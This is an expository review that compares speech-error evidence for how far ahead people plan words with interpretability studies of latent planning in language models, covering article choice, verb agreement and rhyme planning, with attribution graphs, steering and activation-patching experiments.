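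Practice increases w, which strengthens the present and future elements but not what remains of the past ones, so errors should become rarer and a larger share of them should be anticipations. Speaking faster leaves less time for the past elements to fade, so errors should become more common and the AP should fall. In general, the model predicts that the AP can be worked out from the error rate alone, whatever has made the speaker more or less accurate.

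Dell, Burger and Svec tested this with tongue twisters such as "chef's sooty shoe soles". People made many errors at first, and a large proportion were perseverations. With practice they made fewer, and these were mainly anticipations. The AP was also higher when they spoke slowly. Across the different amounts of practice and speeds in one of the experiments, the best-fitting line was roughly

AP = 0.185 − 0.193 × log₁₀(p)

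where p is the probability of an error. On this line, a speaker with an error rate of 10% would have an AP of 0.38, and one with an error rate of 1% would have an AP of 0.57.

Vousden and Maylor repeated the test with people of different ages, who said one word per metronome beat. Eight- and nine-year-olds made 18.9 errors per 100 words, eleven-year-olds 8.0 and students 4.4, and the students had a higher AP than either group of children. In a second experiment, students made 3.9 errors per 100 words at 1.73 beats a second and 5.7 at 2.83 beats, and their AP was lower at the faster speed. The line through all the groups had a slope of −0.254, similar to the earlier slope of −0.193. However, the model's prediction didn't hold clearly in every comparison. For instance, speed had no significant effect on the youngest children's error rate or AP.

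These results support the link between accuracy and anticipation more than they support Dell's model, because another model also produces a lower AP when there are more errors. Vousden and two colleagues had already proposed this other model, in which speakers attach each sound to a moment in an internal timing signal and suppress it once they have said it.

A higher AP doesn't mean that someone is planning further ahead, either. If a speaker's error rate falls from 10% to 1% and the AP rises from 0.38 to 0.57, while anticipations and perseverations together remain the same share of all errors, the speaker makes about 85% fewer anticipations. The AP measures how strongly upcoming words interfere compared with past ones, not how many words ahead the interference comes from.

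### The errors that listeners miss

The main weakness of the collections is that somebody has to notice an error before writing it down. Fromkin admitted that listeners undoubtedly miss many errors. Garrett rarely heard wrong vowels unless the speaker had exchanged two of them, and he noticed that Shattuck differed from him in this. He and his closest colleagues had also made a large proportion of the errors themselves. For these reasons he warned against comparing how common different types of error are, and mostly avoided statistical tests.

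He had more confidence in large differences within one type of error, such as the difference in number between word exchanges that keep word class and those that change it. His comparison of the distances between swapped sounds and between swapped words is less reliable. When someone swaps sounds between two distant words, a listener may notice only one of the mistakes and not record an exchange. Swapped words usually spoil the meaning of the sentence, so they may be easier to catch even when they are far apart.

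Tape recordings provide one check. Donald Boomer and John Laver searched recordings of conferences and psychiatric interviews for slips, and Fromkin found no sharp discrepancies between their errors and hers. But Boomer and Laver had only about a hundred errors from tape, enough to rule out a large bias but not a small one.

Laboratory studies produce far more errors and give every speaker the same thing to say. Dell, Reed and colleagues (2000) had each speaker recite more than 6,000 syllables over four sessions, in sequences such as "hes feng neg kem". Experiments of this kind have corrected at least one claim from the collections. Garrett found no errors in his collection that broke the rules for combining sounds in English, such as a word beginning with "sd", but suspected that they were merely rare. Dell and colleagues report that people reciting tongue twisters do break such rules, although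 they still have a fairly strong tendency to follow them.

The laboratory results confirm that people anticipate sounds, and that practice and speed affect how often they do it. These results are less useful for Garrett's comparison of distances, because someone reciting "chef's sooty shoe soles" has memorised four words in a fixed order and doesn't have to find words for a message or give them grammatical roles. Most of the evidence from slips for the view that speakers plan words further ahead than sounds still comes from errors people happened to overhear.

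### What would count as an anticipation in a language model

A language model would make something like an anticipation if it planned a word for later in the sentence and then output it too soon. Only slips of whole words or tokens have an obvious counterpart in a text model, because it produces no sounds.

Such an error would be harder to recognise in a model than in a person. People often correct themselves, or say enough of the sentence to make their intention clear. A model can't delete a token it has already output, so the sentence it would otherwise have produced may never appear. A researcher could instead run the same prompt many times. If the model usually continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant" but occasionally outputs "accountant" immediately after "is", the occasional output looks like an anticipation.

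An early "accountant" could also have a simpler cause than planning. The words "financial records" make "accountant" more likely at every point in the sentence, and sampling sometimes picks an unlikely token. The researcher would have to show that the model outputs the planned word early more often than the context alone would explain. She could compare how often "accountant" and "auditor" appear early, since "auditor" fits the topic about as well but isn't the word the model usually produces later. The evidence would be stronger still if removing the features for "accountant" made the early outputs rarer.

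In a related test, reported in an appendix to their experiment on "a" and "an", Hanna and Ameisen amplified features that represented a planned noun while models of five sizes continued simple children's stories. The models often produced the noun, but seldom put "a" or "an" directly before it. Hanna and Ameisen wanted to know whether the noun features themselves make the article more likely. They concluded that the noun features do so mainly through other features, which favour "a" or "an" and apparently were not active in most of the stories.

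The result resembles an anticipation in that a word comes out without the preparation that should precede it. This is only an analogy, because the researchers chose the word and forced it on the model. The stories gave the model no reason to plan for an accountant, whereas the speaker who said "cuff of coffee" was going to say "coffee" anyway. A missing "a" or "an" is also not necessarily a mistake, since "the accountant" and "her accountant" are correct English but would count as lacking the article.

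In a separate test with features for other words, Hanna and Ameisen found that steering too strongly towards a word could make models output it where it did not fit, or output nothing else. Without steering, a story that began "Once upon a time, there was a" continued with a young girl named Lily. With steering towards "day", it continued "day when all the day of day day day". Activation that is too strong can therefore make a model output a word at the wrong point, but the test doesn't show that a model's own plans ever become strong enough to do this.

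## Early words that depend on later ones

A German speaker who wants to say that a girl is helping a man can use the verb "helfen", which takes "dem Mann", or "unterstützen", which takes "den Mann". In a subordinate clause the verb comes last, as in "wie das Mädchen dem Mann hilft" (literally "how the girl the man helps"), so the speaker has to say the article before the verb that determines it. Both verbs fit the same event, so she can't work out the article from the message alone. To get it right reliably, she needs to have chosen the verb by the time she says "dem".

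Speakers who don't look ahead can get stuck. Schriefers, Teruel and Meinshausen (1998), in *Producing Simple Sentences*, repeat an example from the linguist Koenraad de Smedt. A speaker who begins a German sentence with "der Film", the form for a subject, can't then make the film the object by saying that someone wanted to see it. Germans do say "Der Mann, den habe ich im Zug gesehen" ("The man, him I saw on the train"), which sounds natural but may be a repair in which the speaker starts with the subject form and then supplies the object form "den".

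Choosing between "a" and "an" in English poses the same problem on a smaller scale. A language model can't take back a token, so it has to choose without making repairs.

### Verbs at the end of the clause

Many theories of speaking, including Bock and Levelt's, give the verb a central role in grammatical encoding because its lemma specifies which participant becomes the subject and which the object. "Receive", for example, makes the recipient the subject. In the strongest version of this view, speakers must select the verb before they say the first word, even if the verb comes last. The alternative is that speakers can usually start building the sentence from the message alone, since the kind of action largely determines whether there will be an object.

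An early Dutch study by Gerard Kempen and Pieter Huijbers (1983) favoured the first view. People took longer to name an action than to name the person doing it, and they took about as long to start saying "man greets" as to start saying "greets" alone. They seemed to wait for the verb even when it came second. But they may have been waiting to recognise the action rather than to find the word for it.

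Schriefers and his colleagues used picture-word interference, with verbs as distractors, to test whether speakers select the verb itself before they start speaking. In German, they could move the verb without changing the picture. Speakers heard the beginning of a sentence and completed it by describing a picture, such as one of a man opening a door. The verb comes first in the completion after "und auf dem nächsten Bild" ("and on the next picture") and last after "auf dem nächsten Bild sieht man wie" ("on the next picture one sees how"). If speakers always select the verb before they start, a related distractor such as "close" should delay them in both cases.

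The related verbs delayed speakers only when "open" came first. Schriefers and colleagues concluded that speakers do not automatically and necessarily plan the verb before starting a clause.

The same experiments included sentences without an object, such as "the girl laughs". The distractors had no effect on these sentences in either word order, even though speakers have to select the verb before they start talking when it comes first. The method apparently failed to detect verb selection in these sentences, so only the sentences with objects are good evidence against early planning.

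Heeju Hwang and Elsi Kaiser (2014) found that English speakers were slower to start subject-verb-object sentences when they saw a distractor verb related to the sentence's verb. Momma, Slevc and Phillips (2015), in *The Timing of Verb Selection in Japanese Sentence Production*, doubt this result because Hwang and Kaiser showed each related distractor twice but each unrelated one only once, and used adjectives rather than verbs as the unrelated distractors. Momma and his colleagues found no such delay in a better-balanced English experiment with 36 speakers.

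### Why the object may need the verb sooner

The verb-final sentences in the German study all began with the subject. Momma and his colleagues suspected that speakers need the verb before they can say an object, but not before they can say a subject. The verb determines whether a sentence can have an object, whereas an English sentence needs a subject whatever the verb is. The object also affects the verb's meaning more than the subject does, as in "throw a ball" and "throw a party". In many grammatical theories, the verb also determines the form of the object, as when "helfen" ("to help") requires the dative "dem Mann", but it does not determine the form of the subject.

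Japanese is well suited to testing this idea because the verb comes last and speakers can leave out either the subject or the object. "Neko-o naderu", literally "cat pet", is a complete sentence meaning that someone pets the cat. "Inu-ga hoeru" means "the dog howls". Both sentences consist of a noun followed by a verb, but the noun is the object in the first, marked by "-o", and the subject in the second, marked by "-ga".

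Twenty-four students took part in three experiments. In the first, they said only the verb for each of 24 pictures while ignoring a written distractor. Related distractors, such as "rub" for "pet", slowed their average response from 761 to 794 milliseconds for verbs that take an object, and from 760 to 786 for the others. In the second, they said only the noun, as a check that the distractors weren't interfering with the noun instead of the verb. In the third, they said the whole sentence, and Momma and colleagues report that the related verbs interfered with sentences that began with an object but not with those that began with a subject.

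The evidence from the third experiment is weaker than that summary suggests. The result for average times depended on how much variation between speakers and pictures the statistical model allowed for. The researchers therefore also compared the spread of the times, since related distractors in the first experiment had mainly made the slow responses slower.

The two kinds of sentence also contained different verbs. The sentences that began with a subject had verbs that take no object, like "howl", and these were the verbs that showed no effect at all in the German study. But the Japanese distractors did slow students down when they said only the verb, so the lack of an effect before subjects is more informative here than in the German study.

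If Momma and his colleagues are right, speakers select a verb before they say a word that depends on it, which would also explain the German result. Someone who says "wie der Mann die Tür öffnet" ("how the man opens the door") could select "öffnet" while saying "der Mann", in time for "die Tür". An experimenter who measures only the time at which the speaker starts talking would miss this. *Back to the Future* cites the German and Japanese studies, and a later one by Momma and Victor Ferreira (2019), as evidence that planning can follow the grammatical relations between words, however far apart the words are.

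That paper also examines how later words affect earlier ones in natural speech. It measures how much easier a word is to predict from the whole sentence than from the first part alone:

log p(word | words before and after) − log p(word | words before)

In "It's not against the law to send alligators through the mail", few people would guess "send" from the words before it, but it is a good guess once they know the rest. In recordings, speakers tended to pronounce a word more briefly when the later words made it much easier to guess. When they said a wrong word, it was more likely to fit what they had already said and less likely to fit what they were about to say.

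Speakers' later words therefore seem to influence their earlier ones, but the intended message may explain the link. Someone with the idea of posting an alligator would favour "send" even before choosing the word "mail". The experiments with distractors come closer to showing that speakers have already selected a particular later word.

### "A" or "an" in models of different sizes

Hanna and Ameisen gave language models three tasks in which a short early word has to agree with a later one.

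| Task | Example of a prompt | Early word | Later word | Number of prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a / an | Someone who handles financial records is | an | accountant | 458 |
| is / are | There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there | is | 1 | 360 |
| el / la | El animal marino con ocho tentáculos es ("The sea animal with eight tentacles is") | el | pulpo | 411 |

They used five Qwen-3 models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The models have between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

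A model that always output "a" would be right on 77% of the prompts in the first task without planning. Hanna and Ameisen therefore report recall separately for each article. Recall for "an" is the share of prompts requiring "an" on which the model outputs "an".

All five models had a recall above 0.8 for "a", but only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, had one that high for "an". The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters sometimes output "an", and those with 0.6 and 1.7 billion never did. Similarly, every model could output "are", but the smaller ones mostly failed to output "is" when one animal was left, while the 8- and 14-billion models always got it right.

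The small models produced sentences like "there are 1 dog", with the right number after the wrong verb. They could do the subtraction in time to output the number, but didn't use the result one token earlier to choose the verb.

The researchers also forced models to continue from the wrong verb. The small models still gave the correct number almost every time. The 14-billion-parameter model often changed the number, and after a wrong "is" it tended to output "1" regardless of the sum. In the "a" and "an" task, even the best models output the expected noun after the wrong article only 30 to 40% of the time.

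### How the accountant feature affects the article

Hanna and Ameisen drew an attribution graph to find out how the 14-billion-parameter model produces "an". The graph shows which features raised or lowered the activity of others as the model computed its output. At the word "is", a feature for accountants and accounting was already active. It activated features that make words beginning with "acc" more likely, and these activated features that make "an" more likely.

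Setting the features for the planned noun to zero made the correct article less likely, and multiplying them by five made it much more likely. Both changes worked almost only on prompts that required "an". The article "a" is more common, and the models seem to output it by default, so a correct "a" is little evidence that a model has planned the noun.

Multiplying the features for the planned noun by five also helped the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models, which suggests that they have much the same mechanism but don't always use it. Far fewer of these features were active when these models wrongly output "a" than when they correctly output "an". The smallest models rarely had any active.

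The accountant feature could also favour "an" in a simpler way, without the model working back from the noun. Each feature adds a direction to the residual stream, and the direction for "accountant" might happen to resemble the one that raises the score of "an". If the model also generally tended to output some article at this point, that resemblance would be enough to make it choose "an".

Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the noun features again while holding all other features at their original values. The noun features could then affect the output directly, but not by activating features for "an". Setting them to zero did less harm than before, and multiplying them by five made the right article less likely about as often as more likely. Most of the effect therefore depends on intermediate features such as those for "an".

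### Whether "an accountant" is stored as one unit

A sceptic could accept all of this and still deny that the model plans. Models often split a long word into several tokens, and we wouldn't normally say that a model plans the end of "accountant" when it outputs the first part. The model may likewise treat "an accountant" as one long word that begins with "an".

Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models do the same with "is" and "1" in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where a stored unit is much less plausible. Setting the features for the number to zero made "is" less likely, and strengthening them made it more likely. This is a good reply for the verb task, but a model could still store common phrases such as "an accountant" and use another method for numbers. A test with rare nouns that the model had hardly ever seen after an article would address the objection more directly.

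The objection also matters less for the comparison with people than for the definition of latent planning. If the model retrieves "an accountant" as a unit, the noun is still within its planning scope when it outputs "an", even though it didn't use the noun to choose the article.

### Spanish articles and Chinese measure words

The Spanish task gave weaker results. Recall for "la" improved with model size but never exceeded 0.6, and changing the features for the planned noun had little effect. Hanna and Ameisen think the main reason is that few such features were active, perhaps because Qwen-3 is not very good at languages other than English and Chinese. The active ones often represented the English word, which has no grammatical gender.

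Chinese, which the models handle well, has a similar dependency. Speakers put a measure word between a number and a noun, and the choice of measure word depends on the noun, much like "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". Horses take "pǐ" and cows take "tóu" ("head"). Hanna and Ameisen wrote ten sentences that stopped just before the measure word, such as "He saw four knights riding four". They weakened the features for the expected noun, strengthened those for the noun from another sentence, and checked whether the model switched to the other noun's measure word. The least successful model switched in 20% of cases and the most successful in 52%, and larger models generally did better.

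When the researchers again held the other features fixed, the effect was about half as large, so part of it was direct. They suggest that some measure words are close enough in meaning to their nouns that a feature for the noun could favour the measure word without any intermediate step. The test used only ten sentences, so it mainly shows that the results are not limited to English.

### Steering the answer to a question

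Maar and colleagues ran their question-answering task on 23 models from four families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. In this task, they steer a model from one noun towards another that takes the other article, as with "an elephant" and "a whale". Some questions suggested one of the two nouns, while others were neutral and could be answered with either, such as "What large mammal is endangered?"

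For each model, they steered before the answer began, at whichever position near the end of the question worked best. This was usually the last word, but for Llama and Qwen models answering neutral questions it was the question mark.

Steering made the other noun more common in the answers and shifted the articles in the right direction in all 23 models. For example, models steered from "eye" towards "heart" output "an" less often and "a" more often. But steered models gave the new noun much less often than models did when asked for it directly. Maar and his colleagues think the plan for an answer is probably spread over several positions and layers, so changing one of them replaces only part of the plan.

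These results extend to much smaller models than Hanna and Ameisen's, but Hanna and Ameisen tested whether a model chooses the right article unaided, while Maar and his colleagues tested whether pushing it towards another noun changes the article. A small model could usually get "an" wrong on its own and still output it more often when pushed towards a noun that needs it. The question task was also easier, because the researchers kept only questions that at least two of three fairly small models had answered correctly, and each prompt included one worked example with "a" and one with "an".

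Steering could also have changed the article first and the noun only as a result. The questions used to find the direction from "eye" to "heart" differ in both the answer and its article. If the direction mainly makes the model output "a", the model might then choose "heart" because "a eye" is ungrammatical. This would happen especially easily with neutral questions, where both nouns are reasonable answers.

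Maar and his colleagues checked for a similar problem in a smaller experiment on "is" and "are" with Gemma 3, Google's 27-billion-parameter model. One question was "There were 7 keys but 4 were lost. How many keys are left?", and the answer began "Now there". Steering from "3" towards "1" made the model output "is" 93% of the time and "1" 58% of the time. When the researchers added "is" to the prompt without steering, the model never output "1", so the steering must have carried information about the number as well as the verb.

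This effect was far from typical. Across the test questions whose answer was "3", the model switched to "is" only 9.4% of the time. There were only ten such questions, so a single question at 93% would account for almost all of that average. In the other direction, from "1" towards "3", steering changed the verb to "are" in 53% of cases but never changed the number to "3", so it seems to have pushed the model only towards the plural. The experiment shows that a planned number can affect the verb in at least one case, but not that it usually does.

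Neither Hanna and Ameisen nor Maar and colleagues tested verbs at the end of a clause. German would allow a close counterpart to the experiments on people, using verb pairs such as "helfen" and "unterstützen". A researcher could choose prompts after which a model reliably writes "dem Mann hilft", look for a feature for "hilft" before the article, and set it to zero to see whether "dem" becomes less likely. Because the two verbs can describe the same event, the test could help show whether the model had prepared a particular word or only its meaning.

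## Rhyme planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In "an accountant", the article comes directly before the noun it depends on. A rhyme needs more preparation, because a whole line has to lead up to a word with the right sound. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) investigated whether a language model chooses that word before it starts the line. They worked at Anthropic and studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model the company released in October 2024.

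The prompt for Claude 3.5 Haiku contained the heading "A rhyming couplet" and a first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Choosing the most likely token at each step, the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

### Improvising a rhyme or choosing it first

The model could have improvised, writing "His hunger was like a starving" without planning the ending and then looking for a word that made sense and rhymed with "grab it". But there might have been no such word. Alternatively, it could have chosen "rabbit" first and written a line to fit.

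If the model improvises, it should combine information about rhyme and meaning at "starving", and the earlier words shouldn't depend on which rhyme it uses. If it chooses the rhyme first, it should represent "rabbit" before it writes "His", and changing that representation should change both the last word and the words leading up to it.

According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the researchers set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. This makes it somewhat less likely that they found planning because they hoped to.

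### Building an attribution graph

Their main tool was the attribution graph, which Hanna and Ameisen also used to study the "an accountant" example. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) explains how to build one. It is hard to read a plan directly from the network's units because many of them take part in several unrelated computations. The researchers therefore train a second model, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the network's MLPs using features that are easier to interpret.

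At each layer ℓ, the transcoder takes the residual stream xₗ and computes how active each of its features is:

aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

Eₗ is a table of numbers learned in training, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. The transcoder then reconstructs the output of the MLP at that layer from the features of this layer and all earlier ones:

ŷₗ = D₁,ₗ a₁ + D₂,ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗ,ₗ aₗ

The D tables, also learned, determine how much each feature contributes. Training brings ŷₗ close to the MLP's real output, while a penalty keeps the number of active features small. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but typically only about a hundred are active at any token. Researchers label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

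Replacing the MLPs with the transcoder produces a replacement model that only roughly copies the original. In a test on a smaller, 18-layer network, the best replacement model predicted the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original got wrong and easy prompts, which it predicted with more than 80% confidence.

For each prompt they study, the researchers correct the copy by adding whatever the transcoder missed at each point and reusing the original model's attention weights. The corrected copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, but nobody can interpret the corrections.

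Because the attention weights are now fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

contribution of s to t = activity of s × weight from s to t

For example, a "rabbit" feature with an activity of 4 and a weight of 0.5 adds 2 to the input of the next feature. To explain why the model output "rabbit", the researchers start from that token's score, find the features that contributed to it, and trace the contributors to those features back to the words of the prompt. Finally, they remove the minor contributors and group similar features by hand. The removal typically cuts the size of the graph by a factor of ten and the share of the behaviour it explains by 20%.

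### From "grab it" to "rabbit"

The graph for "rabbit" looked like planning rather than improvisation. Many of the important features were active at the line break, which is a token of its own between the two lines. Features at "it" activated features for rhymes with "eet", "it" and "et", which activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break. These then activated features at "starving" that made "rabbit" the likely next token. So the model already represented "rabbit" seven words before writing it.

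The association between carrots and rabbits does not explain why "habit" was also activated. It should also have activated "rabbit" earlier, but the features for both words were active only at the line break. "Carrot" may still have helped the model prefer "rabbit" to "habit".

A graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and her colleagues' conclusions would be weak without experiments on Claude itself.

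The researchers changed the features at the line break in the original model and measured the probability of each possible last word. To suppress a feature, they set it to a negative multiple of its normal activity, a stronger change than setting it to zero. Suppressing or adding features for planned words and rhyme sounds had a strong effect on the last word.

In another test, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and added a feature for "green" that they had found in a different poem. They tried this at each token separately, and it changed the last word only when done at the line break. If the feature just made "green" more likely wherever it was active, it should have worked at least as well at "starving". The model apparently stores the planned word at the line break and retrieves it later through attention. The graph can't show how the model retrieves the word at the right moment, because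 it takes the attention weights as given.

### How "rabbit" leads to "like"

The researchers made a second graph, for the word "like", to check whether the planned word also shaped the middle of the line. The same "rabbit" features at the line break activated comparison features, which are normally active before phrases such as "like a". These comparison features then promoted "like". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model replaced "like" with a transition that suited "habit".

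The couplet therefore meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions for latent planning, forward and backward. Lindsey and colleagues report a similar result outside poetry, in which the model worked backwards from an answer a user suggested.

The researchers also let the model rewrite the whole second line, taking 500 samples for each experiment. With "rabbit" suppressed, it could write a sensible line ending in "habit". With "green" added, it could write one ending in "green", although this no longer rhymed with "grab it". The model seems to have written towards whichever word was in place at the line break, whether or not it rhymed. However, the researchers had forced "green" on the model, so this doesn't show that it would write towards a non-rhyming word it had chosen itself.

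### Injecting "rabbit" and "green" into other poems

Lindsey and colleagues then added the "rabbit" or "green" features to a random sample of 25 poems. They report that the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases, and list these successes:

| First line | Second line with "rabbit" added | Second line with "green" added |
|---|---|---|
| The silver moon casts its gentle light | Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit | Upon the meadow's verdant green |
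| The clouds are gray, the raindrops fall | Soft and slow like a timid hare | And all the world is wet and green |
| Boxes of books, a reader's delight | Filled with stories that make pages hop and bounce like a rabbit | Shelves lined with stories, vibrant and green |
| There once was a bot named Claude | Who loved to chat like a rabbit | Who tried to be helpful and green |

One of the "rabbit" successes ends in "hare". Either the researchers also counted words with a similar meaning, or they listed this line by mistake. If they tried both words in every poem, there were 35 successes in 50 cases, and leaving out "hare" would lower the success rate only from 70% to 68%. Any other near misses among the unlisted successes would lower it further. The experiment would still show a large effect, since few of these poems would otherwise have ended in "rabbit" or "green".

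Since adding the "rabbit" feature can produce the "hare" line, the feature probably represents the animal at least partly, and the model may still have to choose the exact word later. In the original couplet, the features for the sound of "grab it" could have led the model to choose "rabbit" over "hare".

Most of the lines are grammatical and lead naturally to their last word, unlike the "day of day day day" that Hanna and Ameisen got by steering too strongly. But three of the four "rabbit" lines end in a comparison with "like a", and three of the four "green" lines join "green" to another adjective with "and". These endings fit almost any sentence, so the model may need to adjust only the last few words. A person who had carefully planned to end on "rabbit" would be unlikely to write "Who loved to chat like a rabbit".

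### Poems without a visible plan

The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. They suggest that the model may not always plan, or that the transcoder may lack a feature for the planned word, in which case the model could have a plan that the graph doesn't show.

The injection experiment helps a little in deciding between them. If the 25 poems were similar to the others, only about half would have had a visible plan, yet the injected word ended the line in 70% of cases. So the model can probably follow a plan in some poems where the researchers would not have found one. But it may not have made a plan in those poems without the injection.

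A more direct test would be to check, for each poem without a visible plan, whether the transcoder has a feature for the poem's last word. The researchers could run the model on ordinary sentences containing that word and see which features become active. If a suitable feature exists but was inactive at the line break, a gap in the transcoder becomes a less likely explanation.

The couplet is also a selected example. Lindsey and colleagues say they gained satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they present their case studies as proof that certain mechanisms exist. The results are good evidence that Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes plans a rhyme, but they can't be used to estimate reliably how often it does.

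The experiments on Claude itself confirm that the line break matters and that the planned word changes the rest of the line. The exact chain from the sound of "it" to "rabbit" is less well supported because it depends more on the graph. A transcoder feature can contribute to every later layer at once, so the graph may show a single step where the original model takes several.

### Planned rhymes in Claude Sonnet 4.5

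Anthropic researchers have since found a planned rhyme in a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a different method. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., 2026) introduces this method, the Jacobian lens. For each token in the vocabulary, the lens finds a direction in the hidden states that makes the model more likely to output that token, either immediately or later, on average across a thousand texts. A transcoder may have no feature for a planned word, but the lens has a direction for every word that is a single token.

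The researchers gave the model the line "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens showed "fight", and the model then wrote "Prepared to face the coming fight". When they swapped the direction for "fight" with the one for "light", the ending changed from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the planned rhyme had also affected the word before it.

This is weaker evidence of long-range planning than the rabbit experiments. The researchers made the exchange at every token, so the change from "coming" to "morning" could have come from the hidden state just before that word rather than from the start of the line. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes the whole line as changing, but the paper reports a change to the last two words.

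Gurnee and colleagues also compared the Jacobian lens with two older methods on a set of poems, looking for the planned word before the second line began. The Jacobian lens found it considerably more often than the logit lens, which treats a hidden state from the middle of the network as if it came from the last layer. The tuned lens, which is trained to predict the model's next output, found almost none of the planned words. This is expected if the model represents a later word at a point where the next token is a different one. A researcher can therefore miss a plan by using a method designed to find the next token.

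Anthropic has not released the weights of either Claude model, so outside researchers can't repeat these experiments on them. In open models, Maar and colleagues changed the rhyme by steering at the end of the preceding line. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) found information about the coming rhyme in three open model families, but found that only Gemma-3-27B relied on it.

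## Attempts to find rhyme planning in open models

Anyone can download an open model and change its hidden states, so researchers could check whether other models plan rhymes as Claude 3.5 Haiku appears to. Three 2026 studies reached different conclusions. Maar and colleagues call implicit planning a universal mechanism, present in models with as few as 1 billion parameters. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that even the larger models they tested seldom plan far ahead. Ma and Rui found that only Gemma-3-27B uses information about the rhyme at the line break, as Claude seems to.

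All three studies included the Qwen-3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement. Much of it is about what counts as evidence of planning.

### Steering a couplet towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues used ten rhyme families, which are groups of rhyming words such as "light", "night" and "bright". For each family, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 105 first lines ending in a word from that family. The researchers used 85 of these lines to calculate steering directions, as they did for nouns in their question-answering task, and kept 20 for testing. They steered at either the last word of the first line or the line break, and sampled 50 second lines from the model for each test line.

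Gemma-2-9B normally continued the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all 23 models. Most models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed, and only some of those weakest at rhyming did much worse. The method needs no transcoder, and Maar estimates on the funding site Manifund that the computing cost $600 to $800, so other groups could afford to repeat it.

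Hanna and Ameisen worked with features instead. They had Qwen-3-32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, such as coming of age and wildlife, and had five smaller Qwen-3 models complete the couplets. The best of these, with 14 billion parameters, produced an exact rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% when they also counted words that share only a vowel sound, such as "craze" and "page".

At the end of the first line, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the features for its rhyme sound by −3 and those for a different sound, taken from another couplet, by 7. The larger models then switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. Hanna and Ameisen compare this with the 60% of couplets that the models normally rhyme correctly, but they steered only couplets from that 60%, where the rate without steering was 100%. Steering was therefore less successful than their comparison suggests, perhaps partly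 because their automatic search missed many of the features for each sound.

### A new plan or a new word to rhyme with

Maar and colleagues reason that steering at an early position can predictably change a later rhyme only if the model represents the planned rhyme at that position. This doesn't follow for the last word of the first line. A poet might write most of her second line without thinking about the rhyme, then look back at "wing" to find a match. If someone had secretly changed "wing" to "light", she would end her line with "night" without having planned to.

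Steering may likewise change only the word the model has to rhyme with. Steering at the last word worked mainly in the lower layers, where the hidden state still largely reflects the word itself. In one example, Ma and Rui changed the rhyme by replacing the hidden state of "dark" with that of "night" at the lowest layer, which is almost the same as editing the prompt.

There is also direct evidence that models look back late. Hanna and Ameisen drew attribution graphs for couplets such as this one by the 14-billion-parameter model:

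> Fury burns where calm once stayed,
> Hope flickers where the shadows laid

The model showed little sign of planning when it began the second line. Partway through, features that mark the approaching end of a line became active. They directed the model's attention back to "stayed", and features for that word's sound then became active in the second line too.

Hanna and Ameisen confirmed the role of the line-end features by changing them. When they activated these features near the start of the second line, all but the smallest model produced a rhyme more than two words early. Some models rhymed several times in one line, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". When they suppressed the features, fewer than 20% of the larger models' lines still rhymed, although all of these couplets had rhymed before.

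Maar and colleagues found something similar in Gemma-2-9B. Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which separately compute how much to take from each earlier position. The researchers steered at the line break in four couplets and looked for points in the second line where steering strongly changed the model's predictions. They then removed the steering and, at those points, set the outputs of just two heads to what they would have been under steering. This reproduced 59% to 93% of the change in next-token scores.

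The two heads always attended to the end of the first line, but they made a significant difference only at some words, usually near the end of the second line. In one example, the first line was "The house was built with sturdy, reddish brick", and the model had continued "And stood for years, enduring". Steering changed the ending it favoured from "every trick" to "sun and rain".

"Sun and" leads up to "rain", so here the model prepared for its rhyme at least two words ahead. A model that looked for a rhyme only at the last word would not do this, but planning a whole line would involve much more. Four couplets are a small sample, and the researchers chose points where steering had a large effect. Still, both studies seem to describe a model that uses the rhyme near the end of the line and sometimes prepares a short phrase for it.

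### The handoff at the line break

The line break is a better place to look for a plan than the last word, because the line-break token has no rhyme of its own. Any information about the rhyme there must have come from the model's earlier computation.

Ma and Rui first trained probes to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, probes were much more accurate at the line break than at the first word of the second line. In Gemma-3, the difference grew from 0.11 in the smallest model to 0.38 in the largest.

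Since probes can't show whether a model uses the information they detect, Ma and Rui used activation patching. They wrote five pairs of prompts whose first lines ended in words with similar meanings but different sounds, such as "fright" and "fear". They patched hidden states from the "fear" prompt into the "fright" prompt and sampled 20 continuations each time. If patching worked, the model wrote a line like "and hoped that someone would appear", which rhymes with "fear". They call a position and layer a causally active planning site if patching there substantially redirects the rhyme.

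In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers but lost most of its effect around layer 30. Patching the line break began to work at about the same layer, and at layer 33 it produced the new rhyme in 63% of samples (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). Ma and Rui call this change of position a handoff.

They also patched every layer at once and measured how often the model produced the new rhyme:

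| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

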